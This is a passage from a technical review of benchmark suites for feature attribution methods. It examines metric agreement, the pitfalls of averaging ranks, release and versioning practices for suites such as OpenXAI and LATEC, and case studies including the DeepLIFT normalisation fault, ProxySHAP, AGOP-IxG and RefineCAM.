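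Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity. For each metric, Klein and colleagues standardised the scores and took the median for each pair of network and data set. They then averaged these medians within each type of data and ranked the methods. For each property, they reported the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks across the metrics. The medians of the scores limit the effect of extreme inputs, and the standard deviation shows how much a method's rank depends on the metric. They didn't retrain the networks with other seeds, so the results don't show the spread across training runs. They tuned the methods by looking at the maps, then checked that other reasonable settings left the results of the five best methods much the same.

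To find out how often metrics agree, they tested whether a method's ranks varied significantly less than random ranks would. On images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients (Integrated Gradients averaged over many reference inputs) and DeepLIFT SHAP (DeepLIFT averaged in a similar way). For occlusion, Input × Gradient, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT, they agreed in only about 27% of cases, compared with the 10% expected by chance at the threshold used. Metrics also agree more easily on methods ranked near the top or bottom, where ranks have less room to vary, and they mostly agreed that KernelSHAP did badly.

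The main findings by family were:

- Expected Gradients ranked near the top for faithfulness and robustness, and Klein and colleagues recommend it as a first choice, especially when the reference input is hard to choose.
- LIME and KernelSHAP did poorly on images and had low robustness everywhere. They were more faithful on point clouds, which have fewer dimensions.
- Class activation maps were more faithful on images than on volumes, where their maps were blocky. Their ranks also varied more between networks than those of most other methods.
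- Attention methods, which work only on transformers, were more robust than the rest, but faithfulness metrics ranked them either very high or very low.
- The SHAP methods differed so much from one another that a result for one says little about the others.

The praise for Expected Gradients does not hold for point clouds, where its average faithfulness rank was 8.0 out of 14, slightly worse than the middle. LIME had the best average there, 5.2, but on images it averaged about 14.7 out of 17. A single ranking across all three types of data would have hidden this reversal.

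Metrics can agree because they share a flaw. The three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues still distrust them because all three treat every pixel separately. As a result, a few scattered pixels score as simple and a single compact region scores as complex, while most people would say the opposite.

### Results from one data set may not hold on another

Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually carried over between data sets of the same type. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) reached a less encouraging conclusion in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*. They scored methods on 256 correctly classified images from each of eight data sets, ranging from MNIST's small handwritten digits to ImageNet photographs.

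Their clearest case compares DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP (another name for DeepLIFT SHAP). DeepSHAP takes much more computation. On ImageNet, it did better on 60% to 80% of images by most metrics. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the difference was much smaller. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every metric. Someone who chose DeepSHAP from the ImageNet results and applied it to digits would have used more computation and got worse attributions, by those metrics.

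The result of even a basic check can depend on the data set. XRAI, a method that scores regions of an image, passed the weight-randomisation test on MNIST but failed it on several other data sets.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Gevaert and colleagues found fewer differences among their three data sets of large photographs, and Klein and colleagues expect rankings to carry over only between data sets with similar characteristics. Gevaert and colleagues also changed the network along with the data, using a small convolutional network for MNIST, ResNet20 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet18 for ImageNet, so the architecture may have caused part of the reversal. Separating the effects of data and architecture would require testing several architectures on each data set. Either way, the practical advice is to repeat the comparison on data and models like one's own.

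### How an average of ranks can mislead

Suppose method A beats method B on deletion and B beats A on infidelity. Each has ranks of 1 and 2, so they tie with an average rank of 1.5. If a second version of infidelity with slightly different noise is added and B wins on that too, B's average becomes (2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.33 and A's becomes (1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1.67. B now leads only because the average counts infidelity twice.

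In LATEC's results for volumes, three of the eleven faithfulness metrics (faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate and a monotonicity metric) produce the same ranking of all 17 methods. Most of that ranking follows the order in which the table lists the methods, which suggests that many scores were tied. When all three metrics are included, the attention method LRP Attention has an average rank of 6.2, ahead of Expected Gradients at 7.0. When the three are counted as one, Expected Gradients has an average rank of 6.1 and LRP Attention has 7.3, which moves LRP Attention from second place to fifth.

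An average rank also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose A beats B on two metrics out of three. With only these two methods, A wins by 1.33 to 1.67. Add two more methods, C and D, that come below both on the first two metrics and between them on the third:

| Method | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
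| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

B now leads, although neither A's nor B's scores have changed. Ranks also discard the size of each gap, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.5. Averaging standardised scores preserves relative gaps within a metric, but it would not have helped with M4's SynScore, where standardising inflated a tiny difference.

The usual remedy is to group metrics by the property they measure, average within each group and give each group one vote. In the first example, the two versions of infidelity share a vote and the tie returns. But two metrics named for the same property can be almost uncorrelated, and then their average describes neither. Schiller and colleagues had two metrics for conveyance, their term for whether added uncertainty shows up in the attribution of the right feature, and the correlation between them was close to zero for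 the methods they tried.

It is safer to use the scores to check for duplicate metrics. Gevaert and colleagues propose a pilot run on a small number of images, 64 in their example. They drop metrics that rank the methods inconsistently from one image to the next, then drop one of any pair that correlates strongly. However, they compute the correlation across images for one method at a time, and two metrics can rank the images similarly but the methods differently. When the goal is to rank methods, the evaluator should compare the metrics' rankings of the methods, separately for each model. If two metrics always give the same ranking, the evaluator can drop one. If metrics in the same group give different rankings, the evaluator should report them separately.

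Even after grouping, someone still has to decide how much each property matters. No calculation can decide whether robustness should make up for poor faithfulness, so a suite that combines the properties should publish its weights and show whether other reasonable weights change the winner.

### Stability depends on the model and the method together

A leaderboard can also rank models by how stable their attributions are. In their July 2026 position paper, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting argue that such a ranking means little unless the attribution method is specified.

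They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. First they trained only the final layers, then they fine-tuned more of the network. They compared the attribution maps from the two stages on 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times, so corrected mistakes could not explain the changes. The main score is the overlap between the highlighted regions, meaning the area they share divided by the area they cover together. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, both class activation maps, gave these averages:

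| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

Among three networks with nearly the same predictive performance, InceptionV3 is the most stable under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Only these top two networks change places, although Elangovan and Ting call the result a complete reversal. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap falls from 0.720 under LayerCAM to 0.404 under Grad-CAM++.

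They answer three objections. The first is that one well-chosen method is enough, and they reply that there is no agreed way to choose it. The second is that only accuracy matters, and they reply that doctors and regulators also want explanations they can trust. The third is that different methods measure different things and ought to disagree. They accept this and argue that it supports them, since a result from one method then covers only what that method measures. This is their best argument, and it needs no experiment. Even the three-feature linear model is stable under gradients but not under SHAP.

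The experiment is less convincing than the argument. It covers two closely related methods, and the published standard deviations describe variation between images, so they don't show whether DenseNet201 would still lead after a second training run. The overlap score also needs a random control. Two unrelated regions that each cover 80% of an image have an expected overlap of about 0.67, so a high score may only mean that the maps are broad. Fine-tuning changes the network, so an accurate attribution may change with it.

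Elangovan and Ting want benchmark developers to calculate the variance of each model's stability score across attribution methods, and to penalise models with high variance. For their own networks, the variance is 0.00002 for DenseNet201, 0.0045 for InceptionV3 and 0.0046 for ResNet50V2. InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2 have almost the same variance, although InceptionV3 is far more stable under both methods. A network with an overlap of only 0.1 under every method would have zero variance and so receive no penalty. Publishing the score for each pair of model and method avoids this problem and takes no extra computation. Developers can report the variance alongside those scores, but they shouldn't penalise models for it.

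### One ranking or a table

A single ranking is justified when the comparison addresses one question, the metric for that question is valid, and the leader's margin is clearly larger than the spread across trained models. The 2021 comparison in XAI-Bench meets these conditions for its top three methods. It tested how well each method recovered observational Shapley values, and the gaps between SHAPR, SHAP and LIME were at least three times the standard deviations over ten trials. The ranking applies only to that network and those data unless the evaluator shows that the order holds for others.

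If the ranking changes with the data, the network or the property measured, the evaluator should report a table with a row for each combination of data type and network and a column for each property. Each cell should give the methods' scores, their spread, the random control and any ties. A hospital with 3D scans and a convolutional network can then find the row for that combination. If one method beats another by more than the spread in every cell, the evaluator can call it the better of the two for all the conditions tested without choosing any weights.

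## Releasing and maintaining a suite

A paper reports average scores and describes how the researchers got them. If someone repeats the comparison and gets 0.12 where the paper has 0.89, the cause could be the data, the model, the attribution method or the metric, and they can find out which only by checking the files that produced the paper's results.

### What to publish

| Files | What they let a stranger do |
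|---|---|
| Generator code and random seed | Make the same data again, or new data from the same rule |
| Data with fixed training and test rows | Test on the same rows, and confirm that the model never trained on them |
| Model weights | Explain the same model instead of a retrained one that may use other features |
| Reference answers for each input | Check a few of them by hand |
| Settings of every attribution method | Distinguish a weak method from a weak configuration |
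| Metric code | Find sign errors and conventions that the printed formula hides |
| Raw attributions | Try a new metric without running the methods again |
| Scores for each input | Recalculate the averages, the spread and the ranking |
| Licence | Copy, change and pass on the files legally |
| Tests and documentation | Confirm that the software works, and add a method without asking its developers |

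By default, OpenXAI generates its synthetic data with seed 564 and produces 1,000 rows, a quarter of them for testing. The seed reproduces those rows only as long as the random-number software stays the same, so a suite should release the generated files as well as the seed.

Releasing trained weights saves users the most work when a suite is large. Klein and colleagues used existing networks for ImageNet but trained three networks on each of their eight other data sets. Without the weights, anyone else using the suite would have to train those 24 networks again.

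A method's settings can explain a surprising score. OpenXAI's first version used 50 samples for KernelSHAP, 1,000 for LIME and 500 for SmoothGrad. SHAP's low score on HELOC may be partly due to its small sample, which covers hardly any of the possible feature subsets. Someone with the settings file can test this by raising the sample size, which wouldn't occur to someone who has only a results table with a row called "SHAP".

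Developers can choose a licence for their own code and synthetic data, but photographs, medical scans and credit records come with their owners' terms. If those terms forbid redistributing the data, developers can supply a download script and a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents to show whether the file has changed.

The tests should include at least one case small enough to solve on paper, such as the three-feature model $4a + 2b + c$, whose correct SHAP scores for its example input are (0, 4, 5). A test like this takes seconds and catches many faults that would otherwise appear as a strange ranking. The documentation should also make it quick to add a method. In OpenXAI, a developer writes a single function that takes the inputs and returns the scores in a fixed format, and the existing metrics then work on those scores.

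### What the stored maps in LATEC allow

Klein and colleagues divided their comparison into six stages and released the output of each, including the 326,790 heat maps and 378,000 metric scores. The scores cover 7,560 combinations of method, network, data set and metric, with 50 scores for each, presumably one per input. Each combination of method, network and data set has about 865 maps on average. If each score belongs to one map, they scored only about 6% of the maps, and others can apply the same metrics to the rest.

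How much work the maps save depends on the new metric:

- A complexity metric needs only the maps. Klein and colleagues want better ones, and someone who writes a metric that counts connected regions instead of single pixels can test it without running a network at all.
- A faithfulness metric also needs the inputs and the networks. The attribution methods don't have to run again, which saves the most time with slow ones such as KernelSHAP.
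- A robustness metric needs attributions for slightly altered copies of each input. These copies have no stored maps, so each method has to run again.

The scores are useful even to someone who has no new metric to test. Klein and colleagues took medians before ranking the methods, and a reader who prefers another average can recalculate the ranking in minutes. Readers should also be able to tell from the scores whether ties explain why three faithfulness metrics ranked all 17 methods identically on 3D volumes.

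Stored attributions go out of date. If someone finds a bug in one method's code, all of that method's maps are wrong, and so are the scores based on them. Each file should therefore record the version of the software that produced it.

### What changed between versions of OpenXAI

The first version of the OpenXAI paper announced 22 metrics. The 2024 revision lists 11, although one passage still gives the number as twenty-two. Probably no metrics were removed. Of the 11, six compare attributions with a reference answer, two measure prediction gaps and three measure stability. Each also has a fairness version, which is the difference in its value between two groups of people, such as men and women, so counting both kinds gives 22.

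Other changes do affect the results. The number of real data sets rose from five to seven, and some of the original five shrank. COMPAS went from 18,876 defendants to 6,172, and Give Me Some Credit, a loan data set, went from 250,000 people to 102,209. The default share of rows held out for testing fell from 30% to 20%.

On 7 January 2026, the leaderboards on the OpenXAI website still had scores from 2022. The table compares them with the scores in the 2024 revision for a logistic regression on German Credit. Sign agreement is the share of an attribution's top features that are also top features in the reference answer and have the same sign there.

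| Method | Sign agreement, website | Sign agreement, 2024 | Rank correlation, website | Rank correlation, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.846 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.846 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.606 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.938 | 0.971 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.382 | 0.171 | 0.890 | 0.122 |
| SHAP | 0.112 | 0.171 | −0.053 | −0.001 |

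The website shows LIME leading on sign agreement, but the three gradient methods lead in the revision. LIME's lead was one of the main findings in 2022, so a reader who relies on the website will learn a result that the later ones contradict.

The revised scores for plain gradients must be right, because a logistic regression's gradient always has the same signs as the coefficients that serve as the reference answer. The 2022 results for HELOC suggest two possible faults in the code. Plain gradients scored 0.469, about half of the highest possible score. That would happen if the code explained whichever class the model predicted, because the gradient for "will not repay" has every sign reversed. SmoothGrad's score of 0.274 had a standard error of 0.00, so it hardly varied between applicants. In that case, the code may have dropped the minus signs. Anyone with the raw attributions could check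 both guesses by looking at a few rows.

The metric in 2022 was the area under a curve drawn over every number of top features, from 1 to 23 for HELOC, and it seems that a perfect method could score only 22/23, or 0.957. For German Credit, which has 20 features, the limit was 19/20, or 0.950. A reader comparing the two leaderboards might conclude that gradients work slightly better on HELOC, when they have the maximum score on both.

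The website's 0.890 for Gradient × Input looks like a copying error, because all eight faithfulness scores in that row are identical to the method's scores on the synthetic data. The website also swaps two of the paper's column labels in the stability results for neural networks. For LIME on HELOC, the paper's 3.33 compares changes in the attribution with changes in the network's internal activations, and its 13.25 compares them with changes in the network's output.

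The leaderboards for German Credit, HELOC, Adult Income and the synthetic data also leave out the paper's random control, an omission that matters more to someone choosing a method. Nobody could tell from the website that LIME had done worse than random scores in the 2022 results for the logistic regression on HELOC. LIME's prediction gap on important features, where higher is better, was 0.104, compared with 0.130 for random scores.

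The revision gives averages over 1,000 test cases for German Credit, but the data set contains only 1,000 applicants. Either the number is wrong or the test included applicants from the training data. Readers could tell which from a file with one score per applicant.

These are ordinary mistakes, and most suites of this size probably contain some. Developers can make them easier to catch by giving the data, weights, metric code and results a single version number. Any change that could alter a score should get a new number, a line in a public change log and a fresh run of every method. A script should build the leaderboard from the score files, so that nobody copies rows by hand. Old results should stay available under their old number, because other papers will have cited them.

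### Leaderboards and tuning to the test

A leaderboard lets the developer of a new method compare it with six others without running any of them. Visitors to OpenXAI's leaderboards can sort the methods by whichever metric matters to them instead of relying on a single ranking.

To submit a new method, a developer runs it on the supplied data and model, calculates the metrics, and sends in the average scores, their standard errors, a summary of the method and a link to the code. The maintainers check the code and the scores before they add a row to the leaderboard. In January 2026, the four leaderboards mentioned above listed only the six methods that OpenXAI itself supplies. Low demand or the work of checking submissions could explain this.

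Checking the code confirms that it produces the claimed score, but doesn't show how many settings the developer tried on the public test rows before choosing one. Organisers can limit the number of submissions and ask developers how many settings they tried, though they have to trust the answers.

Machine learning competitions often use a hidden test set, for which only the organisers have the correct labels. Reference answers for attribution are harder to hide, because many methods need access to the model's internals, and if the reference answer comes from the model, anyone who has the model can calculate it. On OpenXAI's logistic regressions, a program that just printed the coefficients would get a perfect rank correlation. To hide the answers, the organisers would have to keep the model private as well and run the submitted code on their own machines.

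OpenXAI does not do this, since its data loaders and pre-trained models are public. A shared platform would be a natural place for it. The EXACT prototype already had the other half of the design, a store of earlier results to compare new methods against. But running strangers' code requires servers, protection against malicious submissions and someone to maintain both for years, which is difficult for a research group funded for a single project.

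Generating fresh data takes less work. XAI-Bench, XAI-Units, *xaitimesynth* and OpenXAI's synthetic generator can all make new rows from a new seed, so the organisers could wait until after the submission deadline to announce the seed. With OpenXAI, a new seed also changes the weights and masks used to generate the labels, so the organisers would need to train a new model and check again that it uses the intended features.

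A new seed protects against tuning to particular rows, but a method can also exploit the design of the data. The edge detector that beat most attribution methods on parts of XAI-TRIS would do so with any seed. Organisers should therefore change the design between rounds, for example by using shapes with soft edges. They should also run the weight-randomisation test on each submission to catch methods that detect shapes without explaining the model.

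### Keeping a suite working

Most suites depend on software that other people maintain. OpenXAI takes five of its methods from Captum and the sixth from the LIME developers' package. Klein and colleagues built their methods on Captum and their metrics on Quantus, and adapted both to 3D data.

An update to one of these libraries can change a default setting and therefore a published score. The suite should therefore specify the exact version of every library, preferably in a container, which packages the software with everything it needs to run. Before updating a library, the maintainers should run the small tests and compare the new scores with the stored ones. Each leaderboard row should also name the version of the attribution method, because a method like SHAP changes over the years under the same name.

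Shared libraries also make different suites less independent than they look. If Captum's code for a method has a bug, OpenXAI and LATEC may both give that method a poor score, and their agreement will seem to confirm that the method is bad.

Developers of a method sometimes avoid outdated versions by keeping the benchmark in the same project. SHAP's *Benchmarks* pages, for example, compare methods on images, tables and text, and the project generates them from notebooks on GitHub. A notebook keeps code and results in one file, so a reader can rerun it after an update. The drawback is that the developers are testing their own method.

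Plans to expand a suite often prove too ambitious. Agarwal and colleagues promised in 2022 to update OpenXAI regularly with text and image data, new metrics and new methods. The 2024 revision still covered only tabular data. A group that can't keep adding to a suite can still deposit the final version in a permanent archive, list the library versions that last worked with it, and date the leaderboard so that visitors know how old the results are.

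## Using a suite to develop and debug a method

A developer can see from a poor score that an attribution method has failed, but not why. Data and models with known answers make the cause easier to find, because the developer can change one condition at a time and see when the failure appears.

### The development loop

Suppose a developer wants SHAP to estimate observational Shapley values, which draw absent features from their distribution given the known ones. The work has five steps:

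1. Find a failure under controlled conditions. The developer scores SHAP on XAI-Bench with feature correlations of 0 and 0.9, keeps everything else the same, and finds a large error only at 0.9.
2. Propose a cause that makes a further prediction. SHAP fills in absent features as if they were independent, so the error should grow as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9.
3. Change only the suspected part of the method, which here is how it draws absent features.
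4. Retest at 0.9, and also at 0 in case the change has broken something that worked.
5. Test the new version on data that played no part in the design, such as skewed features or another group's generator.

### The DeepLIFT discrepancy

Lee and colleagues used XAI-Units to trace a fault in the version of DeepLIFT in Captum, the PyTorch method library. Their test is a handcrafted classifier in which some features cannot affect the output. The network calculates a score for each class, called a logit, and a softmax layer turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

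$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

The irrelevant features, which Lee and colleagues call common features, add the same amount to every logit. Adding $c$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^c$, which cancels. For example, suppose two classes have logits $2a + 3u$ and $3u$, where $u$ is a common feature. When $a$ and $u$ are both 1, the logits are 5 and 3, and the first class has a probability of 0.88. Setting $u$ to 0 changes the logits to 2 and 0 but leaves the probability at 0.88.

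The metric, mask error, is the average squared attribution given to the common features, so the best score is 0. Lee and colleagues reported these results for DeepLIFT:

| What DeepLIFT explains | Mask error | Standard deviation over five trials |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, Captum's default version | 62.9 | 80.5 |
| Logits | 0.991 | 0.016 |
| Logits, with normalisation | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Every other method tested, including Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and LIME, scored 0.000 on the same network, so the fault was probably in DeepLIFT rather than in the test. On trained networks, the default version of DeepLIFT had an error of only 0.002, so a suite without handcrafted models would probably have missed the problem.

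Lee and colleagues found the cause by comparing the code with the original DeepLIFT paper. The paper notes that users may prefer to explain the logits of a softmax classifier, and advises normalising the contributions if they do. Captum did the reverse, normalising when explaining probabilities but not when explaining logits.

Normalisation subtracts each feature's average contribution across the classes from its contribution to each class. In the example, feature $a$ contributes 2 to the first logit and 0 to the second, so its average is 1 and its normalised contributions are 1 and −1. Feature $u$ contributes 3 to both logits, so its normalised contributions are both 0.

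A correct calculation can still give the error of 0.991 for plain logits. Feature $u$ raises the first logit by 3, so a method that explains this logit should give $u$ a score of 3. Without normalisation, the scores show what raised this class's logit. Normalisation makes them show what raised this logit more than it raised the average logit, which is closer to what people want to know about a classification.

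Lee and colleagues don't explain why the default error was as large as 62.9. One likely reason is that DeepLIFT divides the change in a unit's output by the change in its input. In a softmax layer, a change in another class's logit can change a class's probability a lot even when its own logit hardly changes. If the logits go from (0, 0) to (0.01, −2), the first probability rises by 0.38, and dividing by 0.01 gives 38. A few rows like this would dominate an average of squares, which would also explain why the standard deviation is larger than the mean.

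They report the corrected score only for the network that exposed the fault, so the fifth step of the loop is missing. Their results also apply only to the Captum release they tested. Users can check their own release by building the two-feature classifier above, using DeepLIFT to explain the first probability for a few hundred varied rows, and looking for nonzero scores for $u$. If any appear, users can correct the scores themselves by running DeepLIFT on each logit and subtracting the averages.

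### Exact answers for approximation algorithms

Algorithms that estimate Shapley values suit this loop especially well. Researchers agree on what the exact value is, so they can measure an estimate's error, even if they disagree about whether a Shapley value is the right explanation.

Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) released *shapiq*, an open Python package that includes a benchmark for developing and debugging methods. For problems with up to 16 features, they ran the model on every subset of features, which takes up to 65,536 runs, and stored the outputs. The package has 2,042 of these stored configurations, from 100 combinations of task, data set and model. Some of the tasks go beyond feature attribution, such as measuring the value of each training example. A developer can test a new estimator on the stored outputs without running a model.

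KernelSHAP and related estimators did best at explaining single predictions, while SVARM, which groups subsets by size, did best at valuing training data. Muschalik and colleagues suggest that SVARM did well there because a model trained on more examples is usually better, so a subset's size largely determines its value. Size is a weaker guide to a single prediction, which can jump when one feature is added. They also used the stored outputs to separate the effects of single features from those of larger groups, and found that KernelSHAP and its relatives lost accuracy when the effects of larger groups dominated.

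In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) used shapiq to develop ProxySHAP, which estimates interactions between features. An interaction is what a group of features adds beyond what its smaller parts add. For the small lender, low income and an earlier default have an interaction of 1, because they add 1 together and nothing alone.

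Before ProxySHAP, the most accurate estimator depended on how many model runs the user could afford. ProxySPEX was best with few runs and KernelSHAP-IQ with many. ProxySHAP works in three stages:

1. Run the model on a sample of feature subsets.
2. Train a set of decision trees to predict the model's output from which features are present, and calculate the interactions in the trees exactly.
3. Estimate the interactions in the part of the output that the trees got wrong, and add them as a correction.

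Thies and colleagues tested it on 54 data sets and report lower errors than both competing methods, often by several orders of magnitude. They measured relative error, which is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared true values. If the true values are 3 and 4 and the estimates are 3 and 3, the relative error is 1/25, or 0.04. An estimator that always returned zeros would score 1, which provides a baseline.

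Exact answers also showed them that the correction can make the estimates worse. Without those answers, they could have seen only that the estimates changed. In tests on 32 tabular data sets, the correction reduced the error for single features and, with enough model runs, for pairs, though it helped less with pairs as the number of features grew. For larger groups of features, it could increase the error even with many runs. Their theory suggests why. With $n$ features, groups of up to $k$ features and $m$ model runs, the main term in their upper bound on the correction's variance is proportional to $n^{k-1}/m$. For pairs among 20 features, $n^{k-1}$ is 20, but for groups of three among 100 features it is 10,000. They therefore recommend the correction for fewer than 30 features, or when $m$ is much larger than $n^{k-1}$.

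This is the clearest case of a benchmark helping to shape a method, although it isn't an independent one, since four of the six people who wrote the ProxySHAP paper also wrote the shapiq paper. Thies and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tabular models are decision trees, which may favour an estimator built from trees, but ProxySHAP kept its lead on transformers and other models without trees. For the larger tabular problems, the reference answers come from the same tree algorithm that ProxySHAP uses in its second stage, so a mistake in that algorithm could affect both the estimate and the reference answer. The results for small problems, where Thies and colleagues tried every subset, are therefore stronger evidence.

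### AGOP-IxG: filtering out noisy gradients

Katakam introduced AGOP-IxG in 2026 as a fast way to explain classifiers for tabular data, and tested it on the linear, sparse nonlinear and interaction data described earlier. The method is Gradient × Input with a filter. It first collects the gradient $g_i$ for each of the $n$ training rows and averages their outer products:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^\top.$$

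This matrix records the directions in which the model's output tends to change. The method discards directions whose eigenvalues (which measure their strength) are at most 1% of the largest, which leaves a matrix $M_K$. To explain a new row, it multiplies the row's gradient by $M_K$, multiplies each entry of the result by the corresponding feature's distance from its mean, drops the signs and rescales the scores to add up to 1.

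Katakam repeated the test with four random seeds, using new data and a new network each time. The table shows the average rank correlation with the reference answer, where higher is better, and the share of attribution that went to irrelevant features, where lower is better.

| Method | Linear, rank | Linear, irrelevant | Sparse, rank | Sparse, irrelevant | Interaction, rank | Interaction, irrelevant |
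|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.066 | 0.516 | 0.244 | 0.534 | 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.160 | 0.511 | 0.409 | 0.466 | 0.496 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.172 | 0.358 | 0.619 | 0.230 | 0.629 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.245 | 0.403 | 0.453 | 0.432 | 0.526 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.521 | 0.299 | 0.400 | 0.461 | 0.431 | 0.536 |

There is no random control, but 14 or 15 of the 20 features are irrelevant, so equal scores for all features would put 70% to 75% of the attribution on irrelevant ones. AGOP-IxG put much less there, and clearly less than its rivals did. Its lead in rank correlation is clear only on the interaction data. On the linear data, it led LIME by 0.011, less than either method's standard deviation, and on the sparse data it led SHAP by 0.005.

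The rank correlations are also better than they look. On the linear data, 15 features tie with a reference score of zero. A method that ranks the five relevant features perfectly but gives the other 15 slightly different scores can reach only 0.76. For a row of the sparse data, the limit is between 0.52 and 0.62, depending on how many features affect the winning class. The scores of 0.516 and 0.511 may therefore be close to the best these methods could get.

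Other methods beat AGOP-IxG on some metrics. LIME put more of the right features in its top five on the linear data, with 0.915 against 0.895, and SHAP led by 0.515 to 0.514 on the sparse data. Katakam also ran remove-and-retrain on two real data sets. AGOP-IxG came last of the five methods on Adult Income and third on Credit Card Default, although the gap between the best and worst methods was below 0.01 on both. Neither data set was used to build the generators, so this test comes closest to the fifth step. But it averages the attributions into one ranking for the whole data set, so it can't confirm that the method explains single predictions well.

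Gradient × Input is the most useful comparison, because the filter is the only real difference between it and AGOP-IxG. On the linear data, the filter cut the irrelevant share from 0.299 to 0.066. Katakam attributes the low shares to the discarded directions, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the filter kept 19 of the 20 directions in the one interaction run for which Katakam gives the number. Multiplying by $M_K$ also gives more weight to directions that are strong across the training data, and most of the improvement in that run probably comes from this weighting.

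This weighting can also produce wrong answers. Suppose a model computes $2|a| + |b|$ and the two features are independent and symmetric around zero. The matrix $M$ then has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the filter keeps both directions. For the input $(1, 3)$, $a$ contributes 2 and $b$ contributes 3 relative to zero. The gradient is $(2, 1)$, and the filter turns it into $(8, 1)$. Multiplying by the input gives 8 and 3, so AGOP-IxG ranks $a$ first, while plain Gradient × Input gives the correct contributions of 2 and 3. A developer could add this model to the benchmark as a unit test and try weaker weightings.

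The method's speed is a good reason to keep working on it. It explained about 1,000 rows in 0.1 seconds or less, while SHAP took about 33 seconds. Katakam estimates that explaining a million credit decisions would take under two minutes instead of about nine hours.

### RefineCAM: sharper class activation maps

In May 2026, Domeniconi and colleagues introduced RefineCAM, which makes class activation maps more detailed. These maps usually come from a late layer and may have only 7 × 7 cells for the whole image. Early layers have finer maps, such as 56 × 56, but these often highlight edges unrelated to the class. RefineCAM enlarges the maps from an early layer and all the chosen later layers to image size, then multiplies them pixel by pixel. A background edge that scores 0.9 in the early map and 0.1 in two later ones ends up with 0.009, while an object edge that scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 ends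 up with 0.504. If an important region scores zero in any of the layers, it also scores zero in the final map.

They applied RefineCAM to five existing methods on four networks and scored the results on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with their own metric, ARCC. The score rose in 13 of the 20 combinations of method and network and fell in seven. For Grad-CAM++, it rose from 0.47 to 0.65 on ConvNeXt-Tiny but fell from 0.15 to 0.07 on Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer. RefineCAM lowered the score of Guided Grad-CAM on all four networks. A refined map had the best overall score on three networks, and DeepLIFT had the best on VGG11.

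These scores compare each refined map with the raw map from the same early layer, where class activation maps are known to be noisy. They don't show whether RefineCAM is better than the last-layer map, which most people would otherwise use.

ARCC also partly measures what RefineCAM is designed to do. It is the harmonic mean of three numbers: how stable the map is, how little of the image it highlights (one minus its average pixel value), and its score on ROAD, a metric based on removing pixels. A map with a stability of 0.8, a ROAD score of 0.5 and an average pixel value of 0.5 has an ARCC of 0.57. Lowering the average pixel value alone to 0.1 raises ARCC to 0.69. RefineCAM multiplies several maps, which usually shrinks the highlighted area, so it can raise its ARCC without describing the network any better.

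Domeniconi and colleagues also used ARCC and ImageNet photographs to compare multiplication with two other ways of combining the maps, so the final test of RefineCAM did not use a new metric or a new kind of data. They had planted shapes and masks but did not score the refined maps against them, which would have been a better and more direct retest. XAI-TRIS could have served for the fifth step.

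### How researchers use the suites

People who build suites hope that others will use them to improve attribution methods. Citation counts are poor evidence of such use, because a paper can cite a suite without running it. Six papers from 2024 to 2026, each introducing a method, a metric or a benchmark, illustrate the difference between citing a suite and running it. The table shows how each paper relates to the suites OpenXAI, M4 and LATEC and to the toolkit Quantus.

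| Paper | What it introduces | Use of OpenXAI, M4, LATEC or Quantus | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muschalik and colleagues | shapiq | Background citations | Its own stored problems |
| Lee and colleagues | XAI-Units | Background citations and a comparison table | Its own data and models |
| Eiras-Franco and colleagues | Quality Gap Estimate | Code released through Quantus | Existing data sets and metrics |
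| Thies and colleagues | ProxySHAP | None cited | shapiq and other existing data |
| Katakam | AGOP-IxG | None cited | Its own generators, two real data sets |
| Domeniconi and colleagues | ARCC and RefineCAM | None cited | Its own shapes, FunnyBirds, ImageNet |

None of the six papers used any of the four packages to test a new attribution method or to choose one. Two cite them only as background, three don't cite them, and one extends Quantus with the Quality Gap Estimate. That extension isn't independent evidence of adoption, because Hedström and Höhne helped create both Quantus and the estimate. The sample is small and not random, so it can't show how often researchers use the packages. Measuring that would require drawing a random sample of the papers that cite each package and reading their experiments as well as their reference lists.

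Klein and colleagues took metrics from Quantus for LATEC, and Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS. These examples show that people use the tools, but the claim that suites have enabled progress also needs a case where a test led someone to change a method or use it differently. The DeepLIFT discrepancy and the limits on ProxySHAP's correction are both such cases. AGOP-IxG and RefineCAM are weaker cases, because their developers report the finished methods' scores but no failure on controlled data that led to the design.

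### Why researchers keep building their own benchmarks

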